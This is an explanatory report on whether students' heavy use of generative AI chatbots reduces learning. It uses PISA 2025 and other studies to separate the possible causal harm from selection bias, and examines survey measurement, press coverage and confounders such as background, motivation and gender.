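# Does heavy use of generative AI by students reduce learning, and how much of the gap is selection bias?

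## What would it mean for AI use to reduce learning?

Generative AI chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or China's Doubao, that answer typed requests in ordinary language. A student can ask one to explain photosynthesis or to write an assigned essay about it. These chatbots have been publicly available since late 2022, and within three years most 15-year-olds in rich countries were using them for schoolwork at least occasionally.

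Students who use generative AI a lot tend to score lower on tests than students who don't. The broadest evidence comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 round, the first since chatbots became common. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that students who use AI for tasks such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment scored around 20 points lower in science than students who do not.

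At least three explanations fit that gap. Chatbots may harm learning because students hand over work that would have taught them something. Weaker students may turn to chatbots because they find the work hard, so their low scores came before the chatbot use. Or both may be true and reinforce each other. For example, a student who falls behind in chemistry relies on the chatbot, learns less chemistry, and relies on it more the next term. Schleicher, who directs the OECD's education work, raises the possibility that struggling students rely on AI more, and cautions that the data do not establish a cause.

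If using chatbots reduces learning, students who cut back should score higher. But if weaker students simply use chatbots more, a school that takes chatbots away won't make those students stronger, and they will lose whatever help they were getting.

### How many students use chatbots for schoolwork

Estimates of how many students use AI for schoolwork depend heavily on how the question is worded. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 45% never had. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 23% did a little of their schoolwork this way, 21% did some, and 10% did all or most of it. *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* (Digital Watch) gives Pew's earlier figures as 13% in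 2023 and 26% in 2024. Those figures covered only ChatGPT, so some of the rise to 54% comes from the wider question.

The PISA figures are much higher. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the 2025 results, only 14% of students in the average OECD country said they never or almost never used AI for any of four purposes: summarising assigned reading, doing preliminary research, drafting written assignments, and "to help me learn". The other 86% include students who used it for one of these purposes once or twice a year. About one in five reported almost daily use, and 46% use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD. Non-users make up almost 40% of students in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

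Growth over time is unlikely to explain the difference between 54% and 86%. Pupils in England, for instance, sat PISA between February and May 2025, according to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*, and Pew's fieldwork came months later. The two surveys covered different countries and ages, and the OECD gave students a list of activities so broad that almost any contact with a chatbot would count.

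Newer figures are even higher, but less precise. In *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, Chatterjee (2026) reported in October that four out of five teenagers use chatbots, a figure that combines schoolwork with emotional support. In the survey covered by The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026), nearly 90% of students on American campuses use AI. Some use is therefore now normal among students, but in the 2025 surveys only a minority were heavy users, meaning that they used AI daily, almost daily or for several hours a week.

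### Learning and assisted performance

A student who writes an essay with a chatbot can hand in better work but know less about the subject than if she had written it herself. The quality of the essay is her assisted performance. Her learning is what she can do afterwards on her own, usually measured with an unaided test, which is one taken without AI.

Students' performance on schoolwork and their learning can move in opposite directions. In a study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June 2026 and reported by The Star, AI use cut the time pupils spent on homework and raised their homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results. A researcher who had only the homework scores would have concluded that AI helps. The OECD makes the same distinction. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports its conclusion that higher short-term performance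 "does not automatically indicate durable learning".

Homework marks used to be a passable measure of learning because students needed to know some of the material to do the work. Now a chatbot can do it for them. MIT concluded in August 2026 that AI can complete most undergraduate tasks and that the university will have to redesign its teaching and assessment as a result. Course grades are also less reliable to the extent that teachers base them on essays and take-home problems, and some of the rise in grades since ChatGPT's release may come from students using AI on that work. This can affect even studies that don't measure homework, because a researcher who uses recent grades to check that users and non-users were equally able to begin with may be matching a strong student with a weak one who had help from AI.

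Whether students know less is a separate question from what schools should teach. If students will always have AI at hand, that is a reasonable argument against making unaided performance the goal of school. But people still need some knowledge of a subject to judge whether a chatbot's answer is right.

PISA comes close to what an unaided test should be. In England, pupils took a two-hour test on screen and then spent about half an hour on a questionnaire. Students do not revise for the test and it does not affect their grades, so they have little reason to cram or cheat, but also little reason to try. The UK government lists motivation on the day among the things that can make a pupil's score differ from their true ability, and the OECD found that "hasty reading", where students read quickly and get the answer wrong, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. If heavy chatbot users are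 also the students least willing to sit through a two-hour test that doesn't count, part of their lower score is due to lower effort. This is much less of a problem in an exam that decides university entry, which is one reason to want evidence from both kinds of test.

### Reading a gap in PISA points

Studies of AI and learning use different tests, so researchers compare their results by converting them into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average.

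One SD on PISA is about 100 points, so a 20-point gap is 0.2 SD and a 28-point gap is 0.28 SD. The OECD set the original reading scale in 2000 to have an average of 500 and an SD of 100. As England's Department for Education explains for the 2009 round, the OECD fits later scores to that same scale, so the average can change between rounds. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports an OECD average of 482 in science and a gap of 258 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. In a normal distribution those percentiles are 2.56 SDs apart, so one SD is still about 100 points.

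If two groups each have an SD of 100, a 28-point difference between their averages is sizeable for education research, but their scores still overlap heavily. About 39% of the lower group score above the higher group's average.

Newspapers, and often the OECD itself, prefer to convert points into years of schooling, at about 20 points per year. This rate is based on Avvisati and Givord (2021). *How much do 15-year-olds learn over one year of schooling* estimates what a year of age and schooling adds to a score, using school-starting-age rules that put students of nearly the same age in different grades. The estimate is about one-fifth of a standard deviation. At that rate, 28 points is 1.4 years, which The Star rounds to "roughly a year and a half of teaching".

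Converting points into years of learning is questionable. In the OECD's newest estimates, which cover ten countries and parts of countries, the yearly gain in science ranges from 13.7 points in Serbia and 13.8 in the United States to 28.1 in Scotland. A 28-point gap is therefore about two years of learning in the United States but one in Scotland, and both estimates have wide margins of error. In the same chapter, the OECD advises against using a single figure to convert differences into years, partly because of this variation and partly because nobody knows whether students keep learning at the same pace beyond the one year measured. Yet when it announced the results, the OECD described a 28-point fall in reading as about a year and a half of learning. Points and SDs are safer, also because "a year and a half" could suggest that chatbot users lost eighteen months of lessons, when the figure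 only describes the size of a difference between two groups, whatever produced it.

### Splitting the gap in two

Statisticians have a standard way to write down the competing explanations. For each student, imagine two scores: Y1, the score she gets if she uses AI, and Y0, the score she gets if she doesn't. The causal effect of AI on her is Y1 − Y0. Nobody ever sees both numbers, because each student either uses AI or does not. Let D = 1 stand for students who use it and D = 0 for students who don't, let Y be the score each student actually gets, and let E[ ] mean "the average of". Then

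E[Y|D=1] − E[Y|D=0] = E[Y1 − Y0|D=1] + (E[Y0|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0])

The raw gap equals the average causal effect on users plus selection bias, which is the difference that would separate the two groups even if nobody had used AI. The raw gap is the average score of users, E[Y1|D=1], minus the average score of non-users, E[Y0|D=0]. Subtracting and adding back E[Y0|D=1], the average score users would have had without AI, splits the gap into those two parts. This holds whatever effect chatbots have on learning, so only the numbers that go into the formula are open to dispute.

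In PISA 2025, students who used AI every day or almost every day to draft writing assignments averaged 481 in science, and students who never or almost never did averaged 509, a gap of −28 points. The OECD had already adjusted both averages for family background, so this is not quite a raw gap, but it is calculated the same way.

Suppose the daily users would have scored 495 without AI. Then AI lowered their scores by 14 points, and the other half of the 28-point gap is selection bias. Now suppose they would have scored 515. Then they were the stronger group to begin with, AI lowered their scores by 34 points, and selection bias makes the gap understate the harm by 6 points.

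| Users' average without AI | Causal effect on users | Selection bias | Selection bias as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | −34 | +6 | −21% |
| 509 | −28 | 0 | 0% |
| 495 | −14 | −14 | 50% |
| 481 | 0 | −28 | 100% |
| 475 | +6 | −34 | 121% |

The share of the gap due to selection bias can be below 0% or above 100%, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. It is negative when stronger students are the ones who take up AI, and above 100% when AI helps a group that would otherwise have done even worse. Both cases are plausible. The OECD finds that frequent users tend to come from better-off families, which would push the share down, while students who turn to AI because they are struggling would push it up. Because the share can fall outside 0–100%, an estimate in points is less confusing than a percentage.

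The answer depends on the first column, which no survey can measure, and much of the disagreement about AI and learning is about how to estimate it. Researchers can find non-users who resemble the users, use the users' scores from before they started, or assign AI at random so that the two groups would have had the same average score without it.

The number in that column also depends on what "without AI" means. Copying answers from a chatbot does little harm to a student who would otherwise have copied them from a friend, but more to one who would have worked through the problems. When bad results lead to more AI use and then to worse results, as described earlier, the comparison has to be with a student who never started using AI. All of the extra decline then counts as harm from AI, even though by the second year it will look to observers as if a student who was already weak had started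 using a chatbot.

Finally, the formula gives only the average effect on users. An average loss of 14 points could mean that every user lost 14, or that half lost 48 and the other half gained 20. The formula also doesn't show how AI would affect students who don't currently use it, and they may well have good reasons for avoiding it.

### Any use, heavy use and access

"Does AI reduce learning?" can mean three things, and a study of one may provide little evidence about the others.

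The effect of any use is the difference between how much a student learns when using chatbots at all and how much the same student would learn without them. This measure groups someone who asked ChatGPT two questions last year with someone who runs every assignment through it. If 80% of users lose nothing and 20% lose 30 points, the average effect is a loss of 6 points, even though no user loses that amount. The comparison is also getting harder to make as fewer students avoid AI. In Vietnam, only 4% do, and they are unlikely to be much like the other 96%.

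The effect of heavy use is closer to what worries parents and teachers, but it depends on whether heavy use is compared with no use or with, say, an hour a week. A parent who doesn't plan to ban ChatGPT and only wants to know whether every night is too often needs the comparison with an hour a week. Light use may be harmless or even useful while heavy use does real damage, in which case a study of "AI users" in general would find very little effect.

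The effect of being given access to AI is the most directly relevant to school policy, because a school can hand out accounts or block a website but can't decide how much each student uses the tool. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. It is the average effect over everyone who was offered the tool, including those who never opened it. If 40% of students take up the offer and lose 10 points each, and the rest are unaffected, the intention-to-treat effect is a loss of 4 points. A small effect of access is therefore compatible with a much larger effect on the students who use the tool. The measured effect can also be small because students in the comparison group already had ChatGPT on their phones.

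## Do students who use chatbots more often score lower?

In PISA 2025, students who used chatbots more often for specific tasks, such as drafting an assignment, scored lower. Students who used them more generally "to help me learn" once or twice a week scored about as well as those who never did so. Students took the test and answered the questionnaire only once, so these findings show how AI users differed from non-users in 2025 but not whether anyone's score had changed.

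### What the OECD asked students

The OECD asked students how often they used chatbots for four purposes: summarising, preliminary research, drafting and "to help me learn". For each, they chose one of five answers: never or almost never, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, or daily or almost daily.

These questions measure how often students use a chatbot, but not how long they use it or what they do with its answers. A student who has ChatGPT write whole essays and a student who asks it for an opening sentence and then rewrites it can both truthfully answer "every day" for drafting. "To help me learn" is even vaguer. It could mean getting practice questions or explanations of a hard topic, and some students may use it as a polite description of copying.

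The group of non-users also differs from question to question. According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, 62% of pupils in Scotland never or almost never draft texts with AI, but only 32% never or almost never use it for any of the four purposes. So about half of the Scottish pupils who count as non-users for drafting use AI for at least one of the other three purposes. Many students in the best-scoring group probably use AI, even when newspapers describe them as students who don't.

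Some students skip all or part of the questionnaire, and they tend to score badly. The OECD's *Executive Summary* gives New Zealand's average science score as 509, but 517 for non-immigrant students and 515 for immigrant students. Both groups can be above the average only if students whose immigrant background wasn't recorded scored well below it. Some of them presumably also left the AI questions blank, so the comparisons omit some weak students whose AI use is unknown. The OECD also advises particular caution with questionnaire results from the United States and Albania because of a coverage problem.

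### Scores by purpose and frequency

For each purpose, the OECD compared the average science scores of students who gave each of the five answers, after adjusting for family background. The table shows the pattern for the average OECD country and the share of students who use AI for each purpose at least once or twice a week. The Scottish Government reports these shares alongside its own figures.

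| Purpose | At least weekly users | Best-scoring group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help me learn | 45.5% | Weekly users and non-users, about level | Daily users and occasional users (twice a month or less) score lower |
| Preliminary research | 31.2% | Non-users | Moderate users (once a month to twice a week) score higher than rarer users and daily users |
| Summarising a text | 29.7% | Non-users | Same pattern as for research |
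| Drafting assignments | 28.8% | Non-users (509) | Daily users average 481; moderate users have less of an advantage over other users |

For each of the three specific tasks, students who never use AI for it score highest, but scores do not fall steadily as use rises. Students who have AI summarise a text once or twice a year score lower than students who do it every week. Using it twice a year is unlikely to harm learning more than using it weekly, so at least part of the difference between these groups must come from differences between the students themselves.

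The results for using AI "to help me learn" are more favourable to AI. The Star reports that weekly users outperform all their peers, including students who never use AI for this purpose. But the OECD describes weekly users and non-users as having similar scores, which suggests that any lead is too small to matter much. Daily users score lower than both groups.

All of these comparisons are for science, the main subject of the 2025 round. If students lose skills by having a chatbot draft essays and summarise texts, the damage should be greatest in reading and writing. Science scores could still suffer, because students also write up science homework and PISA's science questions require some reading. But a gap in science would also appear if the students who have chatbots write their essays were weaker at school in general.

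### Adjusting for family background

The OECD adjusted the scores of 509 and 481 for family background using a regression, a formula for predicting a student's science score from how often the student uses AI for a given purpose and the student's place on PISA's socio-economic index. The index combines parents' education, parents' occupations and home possessions. The OECD then used the formula to predict what each group would score if all the groups had the same background.

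The raw gap for drafting is probably smaller than the adjusted gap of 28 points. Adjusting for background shrinks a gap when the lower-scoring group is also poorer. For example, students in schools that lack digital resources score 13 points lower in science than other students, but only 2 points lower once the OECD accounts for background. The OECD found that frequent AI users tend to be better off than non-users, so here the adjustment should widen the gap. But that finding is for AI use overall, and students who draft with AI every day could be an exception.

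The adjustment probably changes the gap by only a few points in either direction. In the average OECD country, the index accounts for 11.6% of the variation in science scores, a correlation of about 0.34, so students one standard deviation higher on the index score about 34 points higher in science. If daily drafters were a tenth of a standard deviation better off than non-users, the raw gap would be about 25 points.

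This also means that the adjustment leaves out most of what makes students different. Among students with identical family backgrounds, science scores still have a standard deviation of about 94 points, compared with about 100 for all students. Two classmates whose parents have the same degrees and similar jobs can differ greatly in ability, effort and interest in science. PISA tests each student only once, so researchers have no earlier scores to check whether the daily drafters were already behind.

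The OECD also ran a separate regression for each purpose. A student who drafts with a chatbot every day probably summarises with one too, so the 28-point gap may partly reflect other uses of AI. Adding up the gaps for the separate tasks would be a mistake, because many students use chatbots for all of them.

### Is 28 points a lot?

Chatbots had been available for roughly two and a half years when students took PISA in 2025. A typical student gains about 20 points a year, or about 50 points over that period. If AI caused the whole 28-point gap, students who used chatbots for drafting every day would have lost more than half of the science they would otherwise have learned in that time, and few of them can have been drafting daily from the start.

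That would be a very large effect. It isn't impossible, partly because heavy use could also weaken skills students already had, such as reading carefully. But the size alone is a reason to doubt that AI explains the entire gap.

Gaps of this size are also common in PISA. Students with a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intelligence, score 28 points higher in science than students without one, according to Schleicher. Students whose families ask them about once a week or more what they did at school score 26 points higher. Like the AI figure, both figures are adjusted for socio-economic status. The question itself probably doesn't teach a child more than a year's worth of science. Families who ask it probably also do many other things that help.

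Schleicher warns that a growth mindset may be partly a product of earlier success, since students whose efforts have succeeded are more likely to believe in effort. Students in schools that ban phones score 4 points lower in science after adjustment, and the OECD similarly suggests that lower-performing school systems may have been more likely to introduce bans. Any link between chatbot use and lower scores should be treated with the same caution, because students who already score lower may use chatbots more.

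### Lessons in checking AI output

About six in ten students in OECD countries report having had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in their lessons. The share ranges from 31% to more than 80% across countries. Of the students who have done this, 46% do it sometimes, 33% often and 22% very often.

The OECD finds that students who practise assessing AI-generated information in lessons and use AI to help them learn at least once a week score slightly higher than non-users and less frequent users. Among daily users, those who regularly get this practice score 13 points higher than those who don't, which The Star equates to more than half a year of teaching.

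Schools may not be able to make heavy AI use harmless by teaching students to check what chatbots tell them. Better-off students report these lessons more often, so some of the 13 points may come from family background. In a footnote, the OECD reports no association, on average, between assessing AI-generated content and science scores after accounting for the backgrounds of students and schools. Daily users could still benefit, since the footnote covers students in general, but this result is much less encouraging than the one newspapers reported.

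The OECD also asked students whether they had been taught to assess online information in general, and about eight in ten had done so in lessons. These students tend to score higher in science, however often they use AI. Among students who don't use AI, wiser use of it can't explain the difference. Either learning to check sources is useful in its own right, or better schools are more likely to teach it.

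### Differences between countries

The share of students who use AI varies widely between countries. In Vietnam, 52% of students draft assignments with AI at least once or twice a week, compared with 12.5% in Scotland. In Chile, only 6% of students never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, compared with 14% in the average OECD country, according to Cooperativa's *Uno de cada dos estudiantes chilenos usa IA en sus tareas* (2026).

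The gap in scores varies even more. Schleicher reports these differences in science between students who regularly draft assignments with AI and students who don't:

| Country or economy | Difference for regular drafters |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | −36 points |
| Canada | −29 points |
| Macao (China) | +21 points |
| Thailand | +24 points |

Canada and New Zealand both missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards, so their figures are less certain, but no single effect of AI could produce both −36 and +24. Either drafting with a chatbot affects students very differently in New Zealand and Thailand, or different kinds of students do it in each country.

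The second explanation seems more likely, because students everywhere have access to similar chatbots. In Thailand and Macao, more than 40% of students draft with AI at least weekly, so the habit is ordinary there and may be most common among students who are keen on schoolwork. Where fewer students do it, those who do may be the ones who are struggling. The PISA data can't confirm this. Teachers in the four places may also set different kinds of work, which would change what students lose by handing it to a chatbot.

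Family background could explain part of the positive gaps, but probably not all of them. In Macao, the best-off quarter of students score only 45 points higher in science than the worst-off quarter. For background alone to give students who regularly use chatbots for drafting a 21-point advantage, they would have to be better off than other students by nearly half the difference in family background between those two quarters.

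The relationship between AI use and scores looks more negative when comparing countries. The OECD combined the four questions into an index of AI use, and countries with more use tend to have lower average science scores. The index accounts for 16% of the variation in these averages. This is weak evidence that AI lowers scores, because national wealth accounts for about half of the variation in performance, and several of the countries with the most AI drafting, such as Vietnam and the Philippines, are relatively poor.

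The OECD suggests that low-performing school systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for their weaknesses. High-performing systems show no consistent pattern. Singapore has made AI part of its national digital learning policy, while students in Japan and Estonia use AI less and also score very well.

### What the OECD concluded and what the press reported

In the chapter that contains these results, the OECD cautions that they do not necessarily mean AI has harmed science performance. The explanation may instead be "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". The OECD adds that students may do better with moderate, deliberate use. It compares this to its finding that students who spend a moderate amount of time on digital devices for learning at school score higher than those who spend none or a great deal.

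The OECD was less careful elsewhere. In its press release, the OECD (2026) said that students who did not draft with AI outperformed those who did, but left out the warning about cause. On a page introducing a video interview with Schleicher, it writes that higher-performing students "tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". Taken literally, that can't be right, because only 14% of students avoid AI for all four purposes. Even if all of them were in the top half of the class, they would make up only 28% of it.

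In his foreword to the OECD report, Schleicher makes the argument that newspapers liked best. He says that just as nobody gets fit by watching sport, nobody learns without a "productive cognitive struggle" with new material, so AI should be "a scaffold, not a crutch". This explanation of how chatbots could harm learning may well be correct. But PISA did not measure how hard students struggled with their homework, so we can't tell from the science scores whether that is why AI users did worse.

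The Star's headline, "School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns", accurately describes the gap for specific tasks but leaves out the weekly users whose scores matched those of non-users. The article doesn't claim that AI caused the gap, saying only that it "could be hurting" learning.

Other coverage went further, with Hong (2026) writing in *Fortune*'s *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that PISA had found that AI "has led to" a decline in several skills and a drop in test scores. A few paragraphs later, Hong quoted the OECD's warning against that reading. The page's browser title was "AI is hurting student test scores". According to the summary of *What AI is doing to how children learn* (Hindustan Times, 2026), scores "fell" where AI wrote the essay. But each student took the test only once, so the comparison can't show that any student's score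 fell.

El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026), from Chile, did better by putting the OECD's warning that the results do not prove causality in its summary, where even people who read no further would see it.

Some of the errors were about how common AI use is. The German broadcaster DW reported that more than 40% of students in PISA draft texts with AI at least weekly. The share is that high in only ten countries and economies on Schleicher's list, and the OECD average is 28.8%.

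A more important mistake is to confuse the gap in scores between AI users and other students with the decline in average scores over time. Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, lists "excessive use of AI" among the causes of falling results in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). The OECD average in reading peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, and has declined since. It fell by another 14 points between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots spread, and AI may have contributed to that. But the average in science, the subject in which AI users score lower, fell by only 3 points over the same period.

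## Which students use AI most?

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker and less motivated students use chatbots more, which is a common explanation for the lower scores of frequent users. In PISA 2025, frequent users came from better-off families than non-users, and daily users described themselves as more curious. In one Chinese county, the students with the best marks were the most likely to start using AI. But at an American college, students with low grades used AI more often than those with high grades, and surveys in several countries suggest that heavy users are less organised and more pressed for time. Some of these differences make AI look more harmful than it is, and others less.

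### How a difference between students biases the gap

A confounder is a trait, such as motivation, that affects both AI use and test scores. Suppose that a student's score depends on AI use and on one such trait, T:

score = a + b × AI + c × T + everything else

Here AI is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, b is the causal effect of AI, and c is the number of points that one more unit of T adds to a score. If everything else averages out to the same amount in both groups, subtracting the non-users' average score from the users' average gives

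raw gap = b + c × (average T of users − average T of non-users)

The last term is the bias that comes from ignoring T. In words,

bias = (effect of the omitted trait on scores) × (difference in that trait between users and non-users)

Suppose AI use lowers students' scores by 10 PISA points, each standard deviation (SD) of motivation raises them by 20, and users are 0.3 SD less motivated than non-users. The selection bias is then 20 × (−0.3) = −6 points, so the raw gap is −16 points, which overstates the harm.

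Suppose that users and non-users are equally motivated, but users come from richer families. In PISA, one SD on the socio-economic index goes with about 34 points in science. If users are 0.2 SD better off, the bias is 34 × 0.2 = +6.8 points. If the true effect of AI use is −10 points, the raw gap is −3.2, which understates the harm by about two-thirds.

A trait that has no effect on scores causes no bias, even if users and non-users differ greatly in it. The biases from several traits can be added together if each trait's effect is measured with the others held constant. The rule also assumes that the trait came before the AI use. If chatbots make students less motivated, the lost motivation is part of the harm, and a researcher who adjusts for it will underestimate that harm.

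### Family background

Non-users in PISA tend to be poorer, and the OECD suggests that they may not use AI because they lack digital devices, a stable internet connection or paid AI tools. The lack of paid tools is probably the least important of these reasons. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) report that only 11.4% of the AI users they surveyed at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, paid for any AI service.

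In one county in central China, the share of students who had used generative AI did not rise steadily with family income. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. About 80% had used it. Students from families earning 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month (roughly $700 to $1,400) were 11 percentage points more likely to have used it than students from families earning under 200 yuan. Students from families earning over 30,000 yuan were only 7 points more likely to have used it than that same group.

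The drop at the top may be due to chance, because each of the two richer groups contains only a few hundred students. The income figures are also doubtful. About three-quarters of families report less than 1,000 yuan ($140) a month, in a county where economic output per person is nearly $500 a month. Parents' jobs may be a better guide than reported income. Students whose parents do knowledge-intensive work were 4 percentage points more likely to use AI.

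### Prior achievement

Students' scores from before they used AI are more useful than family background, because they usually predict later scores better. Strömberg and colleagues have exam scores from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, for 8,466 of the students. Students in the top third were the most likely to take up AI, at 3 percentage points above the bottom third. Students in the middle third were the least likely, at 3 points below the bottom third.

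On average, the students who took up AI had started out 0.075 SD ahead of those who didn't, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on PISA. Among the twelfth-graders, future users and non-users had scored almost exactly the same on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022. In this county, therefore, differences in prior achievement would either make a simple comparison of users and non-users slightly understate any harm from AI or have no effect on it.

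The timing of a survey can also affect the result. Among students who took up AI, those in the top third started two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third. A survey taken early in the spread of chatbots would therefore find a larger share of strong students among the users than a later one.

The pattern is reversed at Middlebury. Contractor and Reyes analysed 634 responses from the winter of 2024–25 and compared students with above- and below-median first-year grades. In the lower half, 68.5% used AI at least a few times a month, compared with 54.1% in the upper half. The shares who used AI at all were closer, at 87.1% and 80.8%, and that difference could be due to chance. Weaker students there may be only slightly more likely to try AI, but they use it more often. The Chinese comparison counts everyone who has ever used AI, so it could miss a difference in how often students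 use it.

Part of the Middlebury difference may come from what students study. AI use ranges from 53.8% among literature majors to 87.4% in the natural sciences, where courses often give lower grades. Contractor and Reyes did not adjust the grade comparison for field of study. The second-year students also earned their first-year grades after ChatGPT came out, so AI may already have affected those grades. Still, Contractor and Reyes cite a Norwegian study in which students with lower admission grades, which don't depend on university coursework, were also more likely to use AI.

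### Motivation, curiosity and help-seeking

In PISA 2025, daily users reported more curiosity, whichever task they used AI for. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn for its own sake, was generally highest among weekly users, but students who never used AI for summarising or drafting were about as motivated, as were those who used it daily "to help me learn". These answers suggest that chatbots don't mainly attract students who have lost interest in school.

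Curiosity should help students learn, so the greater curiosity of daily users would hide some of the harm. But students rated their curiosity on the same questionnaire as their AI use, and some people tick the highest answer to every question. These students would appear to be very curious daily users, and they would also score badly if they were equally careless on the test. The OECD also leaves open whether using AI makes students more curious. If it does, their curiosity is partly an effect of AI and not a confounder.

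Motivation matters more for what students do with AI. In *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use*, Pan, Glick and Xu (2026) surveyed 6,793 AI users in the last two years of public high school in the Mexican state of Chihuahua. They grouped the students by how good the students thought they were at a subject and how much they valued it. Students rated how often they used AI for each of six maths tasks and six writing tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always).

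Disengaged students, who neither valued maths nor thought they were good at it, copied maths answers most, averaging 2.69. The average was 2.53 for students who valued maths but doubted their ability, and 2.18 for confident students who valued it. Confident students were more likely than disengaged ones to have AI write practice problems. But in writing, the disengaged students used AI least for most tasks. A student who doesn't care about an essay may not bother to ask a chatbot for feedback on it.

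Pan and colleagues left out students who had never used AI, so their results can't show whether non-users are more motivated than users. But if low motivation is more closely linked to copying from AI than to AI use in general, a study that counts only copying will have more unmotivated students among its heavy users than a study that counts every kind of use. It will therefore exaggerate the harm more.

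Help-seeking, the readiness to ask for help when stuck, is lowest among infrequent AI users. For summarising, research and drafting, they reported less help-seeking than students who never used AI, and generally less than weekly and daily users. When the purpose was "to help me learn", weekly and daily users reported the most help-seeking. This may help explain the low science scores of students who have AI summarise a text only once or twice a year. Perhaps they rarely ask people or AI for help.

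### Conscientiousness and procrastination

Conscientious students are organised, self-disciplined and keen to achieve, and they tend to get better grades. If they avoid chatbots, users will score lower for that reason alone. Ynetnews' *People using ChatGPT more may be less conscientious, study finds* describes a survey of 326 undergraduates in Pakistan in which frequent ChatGPT users were less conscientious than their peers. The students were all in business-related programmes and answered questions about themselves three times, according to PsyPost's *Too much ChatGPT*. Abdul Hamid, Ku and colleagues found that among 200 undergraduates in East Malaysia, conscientious students were less dependent on AI, while anxious students and those open to new experiences used it more.

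In Türkiye, researchers found the opposite. Organised students used AI more for learning, as did curious and outgoing ones, according to PsyPost's *Personality traits predict students' use of generative AI in higher education*. The researchers surveyed 1,800 university students but kept only the 1,016 who had already used AI for their studies.

The findings probably differ because the researchers asked about different things. In Malaysia, more conscientious students tended to be less dependent on AI, meaning they had less trouble managing without it. The Turkish study, *The role of personality traits in predicting educational use of generative AI*, used a scale of educational use, on which students could score highly by going over every chapter with a chatbot, as organised students might well do.

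Some questionnaires measure use and dependency together. Abbas et al. (2024) developed one with eight statements, which university students in Pakistan rated from "never" to "always". The statements include "I use ChatGPT to learn course-related concepts" and "I am addicted to ChatGPT when it comes to studies". Students with higher total scores procrastinated more, with a correlation of 0.31, and had slightly lower grades. Since the total partly measures how dependent students feel, a link with other bad study habits is to be expected.

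### Attention and planning

In *Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork*, Klarin, Hoff and colleagues (2024) studied executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan, concentrate and finish tasks, in two groups of Swedish students. In one group, 385 students with an average age of 14 reported whether they used AI for schoolwork and filled in a 55-item questionnaire about problems with attention, planning and self-control. The 57 users reported more problems than the 328 non-users, a difference of 0.37 SD. Among the ChatGPT users, those with more problems found it more useful, especially for completing assignments.

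If one SD more of these problems lowers a student's PISA score by 30 points, this difference would put users 11 points behind non-users even if AI had no effect.

The second group was 359 students with an average age of 17, at a school with fairly high entry requirements. More than half used AI, and they reported slightly more problems than non-users, by about 0.16 SD. The difference in teachers' ratings of the same students was about 0.13 SD. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Users may become more like other students as AI use becomes common, but the two samples are too small to establish that the difference shrank.

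Klarin and colleagues found no link between AI use and grades among the younger students. But they compared grades with frequency of use for only about 40 ChatGPT users, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Gender

Boys and men use AI somewhat more than girls and women. In the Chinese county, 82% of boys and 80% of girls had adopted it, and boys also reported more hours of use. At Middlebury, adoption was 89.0% among men and 78.6% among women. Contractor and Reyes cite a synthesis of 76 sources in which average adoption was 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women.

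The measured gender gap depends partly on which products a survey covers. Among the AI users in Klarin and colleagues' older group, 98% of boys and 84% of girls used ChatGPT for schoolwork, while 15% of boys and 40% of girls used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. A survey that covered only ChatGPT would overstate the gap.

Gender alone can't cause much selection bias. At Middlebury, men make up about half of AI users and just under a third of non-users, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. Even if women outscored men by 20 points on a test, this gender imbalance would put the users' average only about 4 points below the non-users'.

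Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson surveyed 486 students in Norway (Urban, 2024, *Featured in The Economist*). Women used AI less than men, and high-achieving women were particularly unlikely to use it (Folkestad, 2024, *Reveals gender gap in AI tool usage among students*). This puts some of the best students among the non-users, so comparing users with non-users exaggerates the harm from AI. Rules on AI use may be one reason for the gender gap. When the researchers randomly assigned students to imagine different policies, a ban lowered women's intended use by 37.2 percentage points and men's by 20.7.

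### Time pressure

Students also use chatbots because they are short of time. At Middlebury, about a quarter of the written comments that Contractor and Reyes categorised mention saving time, and some students said they turned to AI when deadlines were close or their workload became overwhelming.

Students with heavier workloads and more time pressure used ChatGPT slightly more in a study by Abbas et al. The study surveyed 494 students three times, one to two weeks apart, asking first about workload and time pressure, then about ChatGPT use, and finally about procrastination and grades. Students one standard deviation (SD) higher in time pressure scored 0.16 SD higher on ChatGPT use, and those one SD higher in workload scored 0.13 SD higher. These relationships are weak, so most of the variation in use must come from other factors.

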